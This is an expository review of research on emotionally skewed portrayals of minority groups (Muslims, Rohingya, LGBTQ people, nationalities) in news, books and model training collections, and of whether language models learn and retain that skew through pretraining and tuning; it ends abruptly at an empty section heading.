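# Affective Skew in the Portrayal of Minority Groups in Training Text, and Its Effect on Language Models

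## What affective skew is and how a model could learn it

Affective skew is an imbalance in the emotional content of text about one group compared with text about others. Newspapers, websites and books mention some groups mostly in connection with violence, crime, persecution or suffering, but mention other groups in connection with a wide range of topics, such as football and tax law. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from large amounts of such text. If they also learn the imbalance, it could affect the stories and advice they produce, and it might remain after the later training that teaches them to be polite about everyone.

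News coverage of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people who have fled persecution in Myanmar, is an example of affective skew. Al-Zaman and Rashid (2024), in *Global Media Sentiments on the Rohingya Crisis*, collected 8,074 news stories about them published between 2009 and 2023 by ten English-language outlets, each in a different country. Their software counted positive words as +1 and negative words as −1, and gave each story a score between −1 and 1. The average score was negative for all ten outlets and lowest for the American one, at −0.53.

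Al-Zaman and Rashid then read stories by hand and found that the negative ones differed widely. A small number reported fights and drug dealing by Rohingya in the countries that had taken them in. Others described killings, torture and displacement, often with open sympathy, and the software still marked an Al Jazeera piece on the Rohingya's flight from persecution as negative. The ranking of countries also looks odd if the score measures hostility. Bangladesh hosts more than a million Rohingya and its press does report clashes in the camps, yet the Bangladeshi outlet scored less negative than the American, British and Qatari ones, perhaps because it also covered relief work and repatriation talks. Because the study had no comparison group and news leans towards bad events whoever it is about, the scores are evidence of negative text, not of skew.

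### Threat, victim, object of pity

"Mostly negative" can mean at least three things, and a model would make different errors depending on which one it had learned.

A group appears as a threat when text ties its members to crime or terrorism. Ehmer and Kothari read a hundred stories in a Malaysian newspaper and found that they portrayed the Rohingya as violent, criminal outsiders (cited in Al-Zaman and Rashid). A group appears as a victim when text describes others harming its members. In *The Gendering of Victimhood*, Buffon and Allison (2016) studied Western coverage of the Yezidis, a religious minority of northern Iraq, after the armed group ISIS attacked them in 2014. The coverage was full of the women's "injured bodies" but mostly left out the Yezidis' own accounts, and its focus on the women drew attention away from what the men had suffered.

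In the pity pattern, text presents people through illness, disability or poverty, as needing help. The stereotype content model, a theory from psychology, covers this pattern. It sorts groups by perceived warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). According to *Disabled or Cyborg?*, a study of how bionics change attitudes to disabled people, the public tends to see elderly and physically disabled people as warm but incompetent, and pities them. It tends to see homeless people and drug addicts as neither warm nor competent, and feels disgust or contempt. Pity is kinder than contempt, but according to *The different faces of mental illness stigma*, which describes the same theory, people avoid and ignore the groups they pity as well as helping and protecting them.

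The difference between threat and suffering shows up in news text. Chan, Wessler and colleagues (2020), in *How Combining Terrorism, Muslim, and Refugee Topics Drives Emotional Tone*, measured fear and pity separately in 567,925 online articles from six countries. About half were control articles from the same outlets and days that didn't mention terrorism, Muslims or refugees. Articles about refugees alone had the least fear and the most pity, and terrorism coverage had the reverse. In the four Christian-majority countries, articles that mentioned Muslims together with terrorism had more fear and less pity than articles about Muslims alone. Those that also mentioned refugees had less fear and more pity than those that mentioned only Muslims and terrorism. Coverage of a Muslim refugee from Syria could therefore fit either pattern, depending on what else the article was about.

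Fear and pity scores showed nearly opposite patterns, but this result calls for some caution. Each score was a share of all the emotion words in an article, so a higher share for one emotion left less for the others. The English and Arabic word lists for pity also matched human judgements no better than chance.

### Sentiment, emotion, regard and stereotype

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is overall, regardless of what it says about the people in it. Emotion is more specific. Fear, anger and sadness are different emotions, but all have negative valence, where valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word or concept is. Chan and colleagues treat pity as mixed because it combines a person's suffering with sympathy for that person.

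Regard is how positively or negatively a text presents the group or person it mentions. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* because sentiment tools repeatedly failed to measure it. Two popular tools rated a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years as neutral. A stereotype is a belief that people share about a group and apply to its members without considering them as individuals.

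The invented sentence "Employers refused to hire the Rohingya men, and their children went hungry" describes discrimination. Its sentiment is negative because of words like "refused" and "hungry", and its emotion is pity, or perhaps anger at the employers, but it does not lower regard for the men. Sheng and colleagues told their annotators that "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" does not change regard for XYZ, because the murder happened to XYZ and is not evidence of XYZ's character. By the same rule, "XYZ was fired" usually changes regard, while "XYZ was laid off" usually does not. Because sentiment and regard can differ in this way, researchers still argue over what a low sentiment score shows.

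The sentence only reports an event, so it contains no stereotype either. But a model that has read ten thousand such sentences, and few others about Rohingya people, may still learn a stereotype from them and write every Rohingya character as hungry and out of work.

An encyclopedia's text about a group may be negative simply because terrible things happened to that group, which makes skew harder to measure. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) accounts for this by subtracting the negative-regard score of a Wikipedia reference text from the score of the model's text, leaving the negativity that the model added. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming a model for the past, but a model that faithfully reproduced a skew already present in Wikipedia would score zero.

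### How training could pass the skew on

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveyed training collections of about 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but not yet much use as an assistant.

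Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers that the model should imitate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the stage that teaches format and the basis of instruction-following. In preference tuning, which comes next, people or other models compare answers and pick the better one, and training moves the model towards the kind of answer they picked. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then use its scores to steer the language model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this procedure with the plain imitation of SFT. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the comparisons without a separate reward model.

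Pretraining has no filter for which regularities are fit to learn. Whatever helps to predict the next token is useful, and that includes co-occurrence, the appearance of two words in the same sentence, paragraph or document. An invented example shows why the raw number of co-occurrences is the wrong thing to look at. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 sentences about group A and 100,000 about group B, with no overlap:

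| | Sentences | With a violence word | Rate | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | about 2.5 bits |
| Group B | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | about −0.07 bits |
| Both | 101,000 | 5,300 | 5.2% | |

Violence appears in 30% of the sentences that mention group A and 5% of those that mention group B, even though B has nearly seventeen times as many violent sentences. Next-token prediction rewards matching these conditional frequencies, so a model predicts best when its probabilities after a mention of A reflect what tends to follow A. The small number of sentences about A doesn't lower the 30% rate, and it leaves the model with less other material about A to draw on.

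The last column gives pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how strongly two things go together. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(group, violence) = log₂ [ P(group and violence) / (P(group) × P(violence)) ]

This is the same as dividing the group's own rate by the overall rate and taking the base-2 logarithm. For A, 0.30 / 0.0525 is about 5.7, and its logarithm is about 2.5. For B, 0.05 / 0.0525 is about 0.95, which gives about −0.07. Zero means no association, and each extra bit means the ratio doubles. B is close to zero because it supplies 99% of the sentences, so the overall rate is close to its own. Majority groups will often look neutral on this measure for this reason alone.

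*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of count to real training text. It searches several training collections for sentences that contain both a term for a social group and any of 735 emotion terms. In a sample of WebText, the collection behind OpenAI's early model GPT-2, fear accounted for 36.00% of the emotion matches for Muslims and 16.66% of those for Christians. (These are shares of the sentences in which an emotion term appeared, so they are not directly comparable with the 30% above.) This kind of count doesn't distinguish being afraid from being feared. "Muslims feared an attack" and "Residents feared the Muslims" both count as fear matches for Muslims, although the first fits the victim pattern and the second fits the threat pattern.

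Early in pretraining, a model would follow such counts quite closely. According to Chang and Bergen, models pass through a stage of predicting from word frequency alone and another of predicting from the previous word alone. Later they use much more of the context, and the counts become a weaker guide to their output. A capable model is unlikely to put violence into a recipe from group A, because the words around the group's name predict cooking far more strongly than the name predicts any topic. The skew should show most where a prompt leaves the topic open. Chang and Bergen suggest reading social biases in models as over-generalisation, in which a model applies a pattern from some of its training text where it does not belong.

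All this makes it plausible that models learn affective skew, but it falls well short of showing that they do. Four claims would have to hold, in order: the text is skewed, the model learns the skew, its outputs show it, and tuning changes it. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. For example, a model trained on skewed text may not learn the skew, and skewed outputs may come mostly from the example answers used in SFT rather than from pretraining.

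### Removal or masking

The last link, whether preference tuning removes a learned association or only masks it, is the hardest to judge. Masking improves outputs in some contexts while the association survives and shows in others. One reason to suspect masking is that the people who compare answers in preference tuning see answers to a limited range of requests. If some of those requests are blunt questions about whether Muslims are violent, the model will learn to handle blunt questions, but the change may not reach a crime story with a character named Ahmed.

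A model that improves on prompts naming a group may still show the skew when a prompt only hints at the group, through a personal name or a dialect. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) gives an early example. Of the 49 violent completions in which the character from the prompt was the criminal, 32 concerned Muslims, and 27 of those 32 came from prompts with a specific name rather than a generic label. *Aligning to What?* (2025) tuned models with several methods and datasets, then tested them for covert racial bias, which appears without any mention of race. Its initial experiments suggested that the covert bias was already present after pretraining and that RLHF did not meaningfully change it.

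The improvement should also hold in tasks that do not look like bias tests. A model may decline to say which group commits more crime but still keep giving the burglar the same sort of name when it writes detective stories. Story-writing and summarising matter here because people often use models for them, and because they are less similar to the cases that tuning covered than questions obviously about prejudice are.

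Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it, so a stronger test is to alter that activity and see whether the output changes. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) combines both methods across five model families. It studies biases such as sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion) rather than social groups, but it found that tuning had largely shaped the internal representations of those biases. A bias in a tuned model is therefore not necessarily left over from pretraining, and researchers need to compare the tuned model with its base model to find out. An association that remains after tuning is also not always a fault. A model should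 be able to state that the Rohingya suffered persecution, but the association becomes a problem when it steers a text about a Rohingya dentist.

The remaining sign is whether the old association returns after a little fine-tuning on unrelated material. If it does, that suggests the earlier tuning had only hidden it. But a model that had lost the association could also relearn it from new text with its own skew. A fair test would therefore use neutral text, or compare how fast the association returns with how fast a model that never had it learns it.

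## How minority groups are portrayed in training text

Nobody can read a whole training collection, so researchers know more about its sources than about the collection itself. News is one of the main sources. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a web collection of about 156 billion tokens that developers used to train the language model T5. They found that Google's patent site supplied the most text, and that the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, Al Jazeera and Wikipedia were also among the top 25 websites. News also provides researchers' longest record of how writers describe minority groups.

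### Muslims in American newspapers

Bleich and van der Veen (2018), in *Media portrayals of Muslims*, collected 853,839 articles that mentioned Muslims, Hindus, Jews or Catholics in 17 American newspapers between 1996 and 2015. Their software scored each article by looking up every word in eight general dictionaries of positive and negative words, adding up the values, dividing by the article's length and averaging the eight results. To allow for the general negativity of news, they also scored 48,135 articles on miscellaneous subjects from the same papers. They scaled the scores so that this baseline had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

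| Group | Tone of whole articles | Tone of sentences naming the group | Articles with an extremism word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | −0.83 | −1.10 | over 48% |
| Hindus | −0.06 | −0.02 | 24% |
| Jews | 0.05 | 0.06 | 17% |
| Catholics | 0.18 | 0.35 | under 6% |

The average article mentioning Muslims was more negative than 81% of the baseline. The gap was wider in the sentences that named the group, so the negative words were not only in unrelated parts of the articles. The most useful comparison is with Hindus, whose coverage was close to neutral even though they make up a similarly small share of the American population and newspapers often mention them in connection with riots and violence in South Asia. Being a small religious minority is evidently not enough to produce such a skew.

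Bleich and van der Veen then asked whether events explain the difference. Articles mentioning Muslims scored 0.95 standard deviations below articles about the other three groups combined. Controlling for extremism, foreign settings, tabloids, conservative papers and the period after 11 September 2001 reduced the gap to 0.65. They conclude that bad events cannot account for the negativity, but their controls are too crude to settle that. An article counted as being about extremism only if it contained one of five word stems, such as "terrorist" or "fanatic", and as foreign only if it named no American place. A report on the shelling of a Bosnian town could easily have counted as neither. One of their example sentences, which scored about a standard deviation below the baseline, describes Bosnian Muslims rallying to return to a town that Serbs held. This sentence fits the victim pattern, which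 the score doesn't distinguish from the threat pattern.

The Conversation's *Yes, Muslims are portrayed negatively in American media*, a summary of Bleich and van der Veen's book *Covering Muslims* (2021), reports that 80% of the American articles about Muslims were negative, against about half for Catholics, Jews and Hindus. The book found similar coverage of Muslims in Britain, Canada and Australia. Another summary, for the Migration Policy Centre, adds African Americans, Latinos, Mormons and atheists to the comparison. Coverage of most groups averaged close to neutral, and even articles about Muslim Americans alone were more negative than articles about any of these four. The summary attributes this to newsroom habits about what counts as a story rather than open hostility. A neutral average can still hide a lopsided mix of topics, since many crime reports about Black people could be offset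 by just as many concert reviews.

The September 11 attacks quickly and lastingly strengthened the association between Muslims and terrorism in American newspapers and increased the number of articles mentioning Muslims, as van der Veen and Bleich found in *What did 9/11 mean for U.S. media coverage of Muslims and Islam?* (2022). Average tone mostly doesn't reflect these changes. *Covering Muslims* found that the attacks did not make coverage more negative in the long run. For a training collection, the number of articles matters as well as their tone. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of C4's pages date from 2011 to 2019, so a model trained on C4 would have learned mostly from text written after these changes.

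### Other groups in the New York Times and in books

Prejudice can also show in how abstract the language is. "John is aggressive" is more abstract than "John shouted at me", and it presents aggression as part of his character. *Language Patterns of Outgroup Prejudice* (Li and Hills, 2021) looked for this difference in 1.8 million New York Times articles. For each of 60 American ethnic and religious groups, Li and Hills gathered the articles that named the group and averaged the valence and concreteness of all the words. For 30 groups, they also had survey ratings of social distance, meaning how willing Americans were to accept a member of the group as, for example, a relative, friend or colleague.

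Language about more distant groups was more negative (a correlation of −0.68) and less concrete (−0.37). Both correlations were stronger in articles that also mentioned immigration, at −0.72 and −0.55.

Groups described in more negative language also tended to be described in more abstract language, with a correlation of 0.77 between valence and concreteness across groups. Li and Hills argue that this pattern is specific to writing about minorities and not a general property of English, partly because the correlation across individual articles was only 0.16. That difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging thousands of articles per group removes much of the noise that lowers the article-level correlation.

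They also used a program to sort the immigration articles into 15 topics. Iraqis, Palestinians, Lebanese and Syrians appeared mostly under terrorism and geopolitical conflict. Cubans, Nicaraguans, Vietnamese and Venezuelans were closely tied to the refugee topic, and Mexicans to illegal work. Groups with positive coverage appeared under restaurants, museums and music. The mix of topics explained 78% of the variation in valence between groups. Crime, terrorism and legal cases predicted negative valence, but refugees and illegal work did not. So a newspaper could write about a group almost entirely as refugees, a narrow portrayal, without that topic lowering the group's valence score.

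Two names for the same people can have different associations. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) studied 93,977 New York Times paragraphs from 1986 to 2015 that contained terms such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender". The paragraphs became more positive over that period, but those with "homosexual" were more negative than those with "gay".

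Mendelsohn and colleagues also trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. In 2015 the nearest neighbours of "gay" included "marriage", "couples" and "equality", while those of "homosexual" included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "adultery". By then the newspaper allowed "homosexual" only in references to sexual activity or clinical orientation and in quotations and paraphrases, so a growing share of the word's uses may have come from opponents of gay rights. Whatever the cause, a test that used only "gay" could miss an association that "homosexual" brings out.

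Single events also affect a word's neighbours. The neighbours of "gay" were unusually negative in 1999, after the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, and again in 2014, when the newspaper covered anti-gay laws and attitudes in Uganda and Russia. Much of this coverage was about violence against gay people.

In English-language books, 58 stigmatised groups had associations about as negative in 2000 as in 1900. For each decade of Google Books text, the measure averages the valence of the ten traits, out of 414, whose embeddings are closest to a group's name. Valence held steady for 33 of the groups and changed for the other 25. The traits themselves often changed. For Black people they included "coarse", "reckless" and "helpless" in 1900, and "sloppy", "belligerent" and "thoughtless" in 2000. The study chose all 58 groups because they are stigmatised (they include criminals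 and smokers) and did not compare them with other groups, so the result is evidence that negative associations persist but gives little indication of how large the skew is.

### Emotion words in four training collections

Newspapers and books are only part of training text. Kadan and colleagues examined training collections directly, using English Wikipedia, an open version of BookCorpus (a collection of books from the web), 250,000 documents from WebText and a small portion of C4. Their word lists contain 735 emotion terms (162 for anger, 143 for fear, 222 for joy and 208 for sadness), 507 terms for gender groups, 167 for racial groups and 332 for religious groups.

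The count runs once for each pairing of an emotion and a group:

1. Read a sentence word by word until a term for the emotion turns up. If one does, set a flag, add one to the emotion's total and stop searching.
2. Read the same sentence again, looking for a term for the group. If one turns up and the flag is set, add one to the total for the pair and stop searching.
3. Move to the next sentence.

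A sentence counts at most once for each pair, however many fear words it contains. The count ignores grammar and the distance between the two terms. The printed algorithm mistakenly never clears the flag between sentences. If it were run as printed, it would count nearly every mention of a group after the first emotion word, and each of the four emotions would get about a quarter of the matches. The published figures are much less even than that, so the code that produced them presumably does clear the flag.

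The table gives fear first and joy second, as percentages of each group's emotion matches:

| Group | Wikipedia | BookCorpus | WebText sample | C4 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12.6 / 40.8 | 22.0 / 41.1 | 19.6 / 44.3 | 14.0 / 57.8 |
| Women | 15.1 / 40.8 | 24.0 / 40.0 | 21.8 / 40.0 | 13.8 / 61.3 |
| Non-binary people | 21.0 / 39.2 | 25.1 / 38.4 | 23.0 / 42.8 | 16.9 / 55.4 |
| European Americans | 14.7 / 45.5 | 23.1 / 44.0 | 21.1 / 43.7 | 13.6 / 63.5 |
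| African Americans | 14.6 / 45.3 | 23.5 / 41.1 | 21.0 / 42.4 | 13.5 / 64.0 |
| Christians | 9.8 / 51.9 | 14.7 / 51.1 | 16.7 / 47.5 | 9.3 / 68.1 |
| Muslims | 17.0 / 36.5 | 21.4 / 44.5 | 36.0 / 25.1 | 23.1 / 44.3 |
| Jews | 16.1 / 41.9 | 16.4 / 40.8 | 28.4 / 27.5 | 19.7 / 45.8 |

The differences between religious groups are by far the largest. Of the three groups, Christians have the highest share of joy, Muslims the highest share of fear, and Jews the highest share of anger in all four collections. The share of anger for Jews ranges from 13.5% in C4 to 19.6% in WebText. The shares also vary greatly by source. For example, the share of fear for Muslims is more than twice as high in WebText as in Wikipedia. Two models could therefore start from quite different associations with the same group, depending on the mix of text their developers chose.

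Among gender groups, non-binary people have the highest share of fear everywhere. In Wikipedia, sadness is highest for men, at 34.5%, and lowest for non-binary people, at 25.6%, so Kadan and colleagues overstate the pattern when they say that sadness is mostly associated with non-binary people and women.

The racial differences are surprisingly small, given that the paper's title includes *Blacks is to Anger*. In Wikipedia, anger makes up 10.7% of the matches for African Americans and 10.4% for European Americans. The widest gap in anger among the four collections is about two percentage points, in BookCorpus. The differences may be small partly because these counts leave out sentences without emotion words, such as a plain report of an arrest. Crime coverage could therefore be heavily skewed with little effect on the counts.

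### From the counts to an emotion classifier

Kadan and colleagues then tested whether models show the same associations. Using 10,030 labelled examples, they trained four language models of the period (BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5) to label a text as angry, fearful, joyful or sad. They then gave the classifiers sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. In one pair, a woman called Tasha falls in love with a man's looks. The predicted emotion was joy when the man was Christian and fear when he was Muslim.

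One of the study's measures compares how often two groups' sentences receive a given label, dividing the lower rate by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and anything below 0.80 counts as bias. Between Christians and Muslims, BERT's ratio was 0.46 for joy, and GPT-2's was 0.47 for sadness. All four models fell below 0.80 on at least one religious comparison. Only BERT did so for race, and only T5 for gender, though smaller differences in the strength of the predicted emotions were much more widespread. The religious tests used just 104 sentences per group, so the exact ratios are imprecise.

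Religion thus stands out in both the training text and the models. WebText has a high share of fear for Muslims, and GPT-2, which learned from it, predicted stronger fear in sentences about them. T5, however, tended to predict slightly stronger fear for Christians, even though the share of fear in the sample of C4, its training text, is 23.1% for Muslims and 9.3% for Christians.

The bias may also come from the examples that taught the models to label emotions, which were heavily skewed. Fear made up 62% of the emotion matches for Muslims, and anger made up 52% of those for African Americans. Some of these percentages are based on very little text. The figures for Jews, 75% fear and 25% joy, could come from as few as four sentences. Kadan and colleagues say only that their results hint that training text influences predictions. This caution is right because they did not train the same model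 on text with and without the skew, so the study cannot prove that the skew causes the bias.

### What filtering takes out

Developers clean text before training a model on it, and the cleaning does not affect all groups equally. C4 began as a copy of a large part of the web from April 2019. One cleaning step deleted every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally written to filter a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this step and found that the blocklist alone had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents.

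Much of the deleted material was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by topic, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those with any other kind of identity term they checked. They read a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but such removals are unsurprising because the word "sex" is on the blocklist.

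They also estimated the dialect of each document, using a model built from 60 million tweets and American census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished C4, 97.8% of documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English. The dialect labels are rough because the model was built from tweets and applied to web pages, but it is hard to explain a gap between 42% and 6.2% by labelling errors alone.

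*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 openly available training collections and found that African American Language was underrepresented in all of them relative to the American population. In one collection, it made up only 0.007% of documents. Most of the automated language, toxicity and quality filters tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, even though many filters developed since C4 was created in 2019 judge whole texts rather than single words.

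The effect of this filtering on affective skew is unclear, because text by Black Americans is not the same as text about them, and neither audit compared the emotional content of text about a group before and after filtering. A blocklist also removes some hate speech, which should reduce skew. But if it deletes people's ordinary writing about their own lives and spares edited news about them, a larger share of the remaining text about the group will come from outsiders writing about crimes, court cases and disasters. This could plausibly increase skew, and someone could test it directly by running Kadan and colleagues' count on both versions of C4.

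### Who is speaking, and to what end

Some of the measured skew can come from the word list used to score the text. Mendelsohn and colleagues noticed that their list, which rates valence from 0 to 1, gave "gay" 0.388 and "lesbian" 0.385, but "heterosexual" 0.561 and "woman" 0.865. Paragraphs would have scored lower just for naming the group, so they removed these terms before scoring. With the terms included, paragraphs about LGBTQ people scored as more negative than paragraphs containing "American" or "Americans", but the paragraph scores no longer supported that conclusion once the terms were removed.

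Even a better dictionary would not show whose opinion a text expresses. Three of the paragraphs with very low scores were a quoted tirade about killing gay people and others, a report that a student had pleaded guilty to stabbing a gay man to death, and a report of the United Nations' concern about persecution in Iran. The first endorses violence, the second records it and the third condemns it. A paragraph arguing that children do best with a married man and woman scored among the most positive because it used words like "love" and "ideal".

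Removing quotations would help a little, but Mendelsohn and colleagues kept them because a newspaper decides whom to quote. There is also a case for keeping them when studying what a model learns, because pretraining text includes quotations. Unlike a co-occurrence count, which records only which words appear together, a model that uses the whole context may also learn who said something and who objected to it.

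Mendelsohn and colleagues also used a more detailed method, based on a list of 900 verbs scored for the writer's likely attitude toward whoever does the action and whoever undergoes it. In "A violently attacked B", the verb gets −0.6 for the attacker and +0.23 for the victim, so the scores separate threats from victims, which plain counts cannot do. But the method works only when the group's name is in the subject or object of a listed verb, which left 39 cases for "homosexual" in 2015. It also ignores negation. One article reported that opponents of gay marriage had never been able to prove that it harmed them, and the method scored this as a strongly negative view of gay marriage.

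## Does skewed text make a skewed model?

Other studies test the link between training text and models more directly than Kadan and colleagues did. The simplest compare a skew in the text with a skew in the model, and the strongest alter the text, retrain the model and check whether the model differs.

### Jewish and Arab people in C4

Dodge and colleagues started with a model's answers to 294,000 questions, each comparing people from two of 15 ethnic groups. The model was UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions, and it had to pick one of the two people each time. One question was which of two women taking classes together, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Each unflattering question had a flattering counterpart. An answer counted as positive for a group if the model picked that group's member for a flattering question or the other person for an unflattering one.

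"Jewish" came out on the positive side 67.1% of the time, the highest of the 15. "African" was lowest at 36.6%, followed by "Arab" at 37.0%. The next step used "Arab" because a simple text search for "African" also finds "African-American". The choice of name made a difference, as it did with "gay" and "homosexual" in the New York Times. "African-American" scored 44.3% and "Black" 39.3%, while "Hispanic" scored 50.8% and "Latino" 43.1%.

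To measure skew in the text, Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in every C4 paragraph that contained "Jewish" or "Arab". Positive words made up 73.2% of 3.4 million sentiment-bearing words near "Jewish" and 65.7% of 1.2 million near "Arab". The text therefore skews in the same direction as the model, but the size of the gap depends on the word list. The list they considered most robust gave this 7.5-point gap. A standard sentiment list gave 2.0 points, and a small list built from the words in the test questions gave only 1.4, even though it matches the test most closely.

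The 30-point gap in the model's answers does not necessarily mean that the model exaggerated the skew in the text. When a model has to pick one of two people, even a slight preference can decide the answer every time.

The gap also varied by source. In New York Times text, 74.0% of the sentiment-bearing words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 69.5% of those near "Arab". In Al Jazeera text, the figures were 42.5% and 42.8%, nearly equal but much lower. A small gap can therefore mean that the text about both groups is negative. The samples were small, at about 1,600 to 7,900 words for each group and outlet, so chance could easily hide a gap of two or three points in Al Jazeera.

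This is thin evidence of a link. With only two groups, the gap in the text had an even chance of matching the direction of the model's bias even if the two were unrelated. The fine-tuning that turned T5 into UnifiedQA could also have added associations. Dodge and colleagues state that they had not shown a causal link.

### Thirty nationalities in BERT

A comparison across many groups is less likely to succeed by luck. Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) made one for 30 nationalities and ethnic groups in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*. Their English model was BERT, which learned by filling in blanks in Wikipedia articles and books and had no later tuning that could also have affected the results.

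To build their probe, LABDet, they kept BERT's internal numbers fixed and trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from them. The classifier learned from over 3,500 template sentences, such as "This day is making me feel happy", none of which named a nationality. Real reviews would have been a poor choice because angry reviews of Mexican restaurants could teach the classifier itself to treat "Mexican" as negative.

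They then ran the classifier on sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral" and subtracted its score for the same sentence with a blank in place of "Syrian". The difference is the effect of the nationality alone. A Turkish model, for example, gave +0.16 for Turks and −0.17 for Greeks, while a Dutch model gave −0.40 for Turks and +0.40 for Greeks.

For the training text, Köksal and colleagues collected every sentence that named one of the 30 groups, hid the name and had a separate sentiment model rate how positive the rest was. They call the average for a group its context positivity. Some of the results:

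| Group | Context positivity in the text | BERT's sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Turk | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Vietnamese | 0.57 | +0.03 |
| Afghan | 0.60 | +0.06 |
| German | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Arab | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| American | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| Brazilian | 0.72 | +0.40 |

Across all 30 groups, the correlation between context positivity and BERT's sentiment was 0.59, so context positivity accounts for about 35% of the variation in sentiment (0.59 squared). With only 30 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.8.

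Syrians fit the pattern well. The sentences about them were the least positive of all, and BERT's sentiment towards them was clearly negative. Afghans are an exception. A straight line through the 30 points would put them at about −0.14, but BERT's sentiment towards them was slightly positive. Vietnamese and Israeli people are similar exceptions. Germans are an exception in the other direction, since the text about them was middling but BERT's sentiment towards them was negative.

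One possible reason is that context positivity, like other sentiment scores, counts both suffering and blame as negative. But that can't be the whole explanation, because much of the text about Syrians is presumably about war too. Some of the scatter is probably noise. "Turk", which had the lowest score, appeared in only 7,000 sentences and is a noun that fits awkwardly into the template. Leaving it out would lower the correlation slightly, to about 0.54.

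Köksal and colleagues describe the correlation as "strongly suggesting a causal relationship". That conclusion is safe in one sense, since BERT could only have learned about Syrians from its training text. But the correlation doesn't show whether the cause is the tone of the sentences, their topics, who wrote them or some other property of the text. Wikipedia supplied over 90% of the sentences that named a nationality, and its English edition has the most active editors in the United States, Britain and India. Köksal and colleagues suggest that groups who write a lot of the text fare better, which might explain why Turks, the largest immigrant population in Germany, scored among the highest in a German model. Changing the type of classifier or the source of the test sentences hardly affected the results, which shows that the probe is reliable but doesn't help identify the cause.

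### Gender and jobs at each stage of training

BERT is a single finished model, whereas *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) followed the association between gender and occupation through the whole of training. The study used OLMo 7B, an open model, and Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection it was trained on. OLMo's developers also published a version after SFT and another after DPO. The study concerns representation (how often women appear in connection with a job), not emotion.

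Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the job. Only 28 occupations leaned female, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8%. They then had the three models write more than three million short texts about people in these jobs, and classified each text by its pronouns and other gendered words. They excluded texts with words for both genders or neither.

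The scores below give the average distance from an even split between men and women. Zero means both appeared equally often, and 0.5 means only one gender appeared.

| Occupations | Dolma | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

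The base model's skew closely followed the text's but was larger. An average of 0.25 corresponds to a split of 75 to 25, and 0.35 to 85 to 15. The scoring may have added to the difference, since dropping texts that mention both genders removes some of the most balanced ones.

After DPO the average score was 0.25 again, as in Dolma, but the score ignores direction, and this version over-represented women in most occupations. Healthcare support was almost evenly split in Dolma and in the base model's output but became heavily lopsided after tuning. The tuning data doesn't obviously explain the reversal, because it also leaned male. In the SFT examples, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the preference data, the answers that judges preferred had an average gender imbalance of 12.8%, against 20.4% for the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the contrast between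 preferred and rejected answers pushed the model away from male defaults. If so, counting words in a model's tuning data is a poor way to predict what it will write.

The comparison between the base model and the tuned versions has a serious flaw. The tuned versions received questions, but the base model could not answer questions coherently, so it received unfinished statements to continue. The fall from 0.35 to 0.21 therefore mixes the effect of SFT with that of a different prompt. The link between Dolma and the base model doesn't have this problem, and it held across all the prompts and sampling settings tested.

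### Tracing outputs to documents

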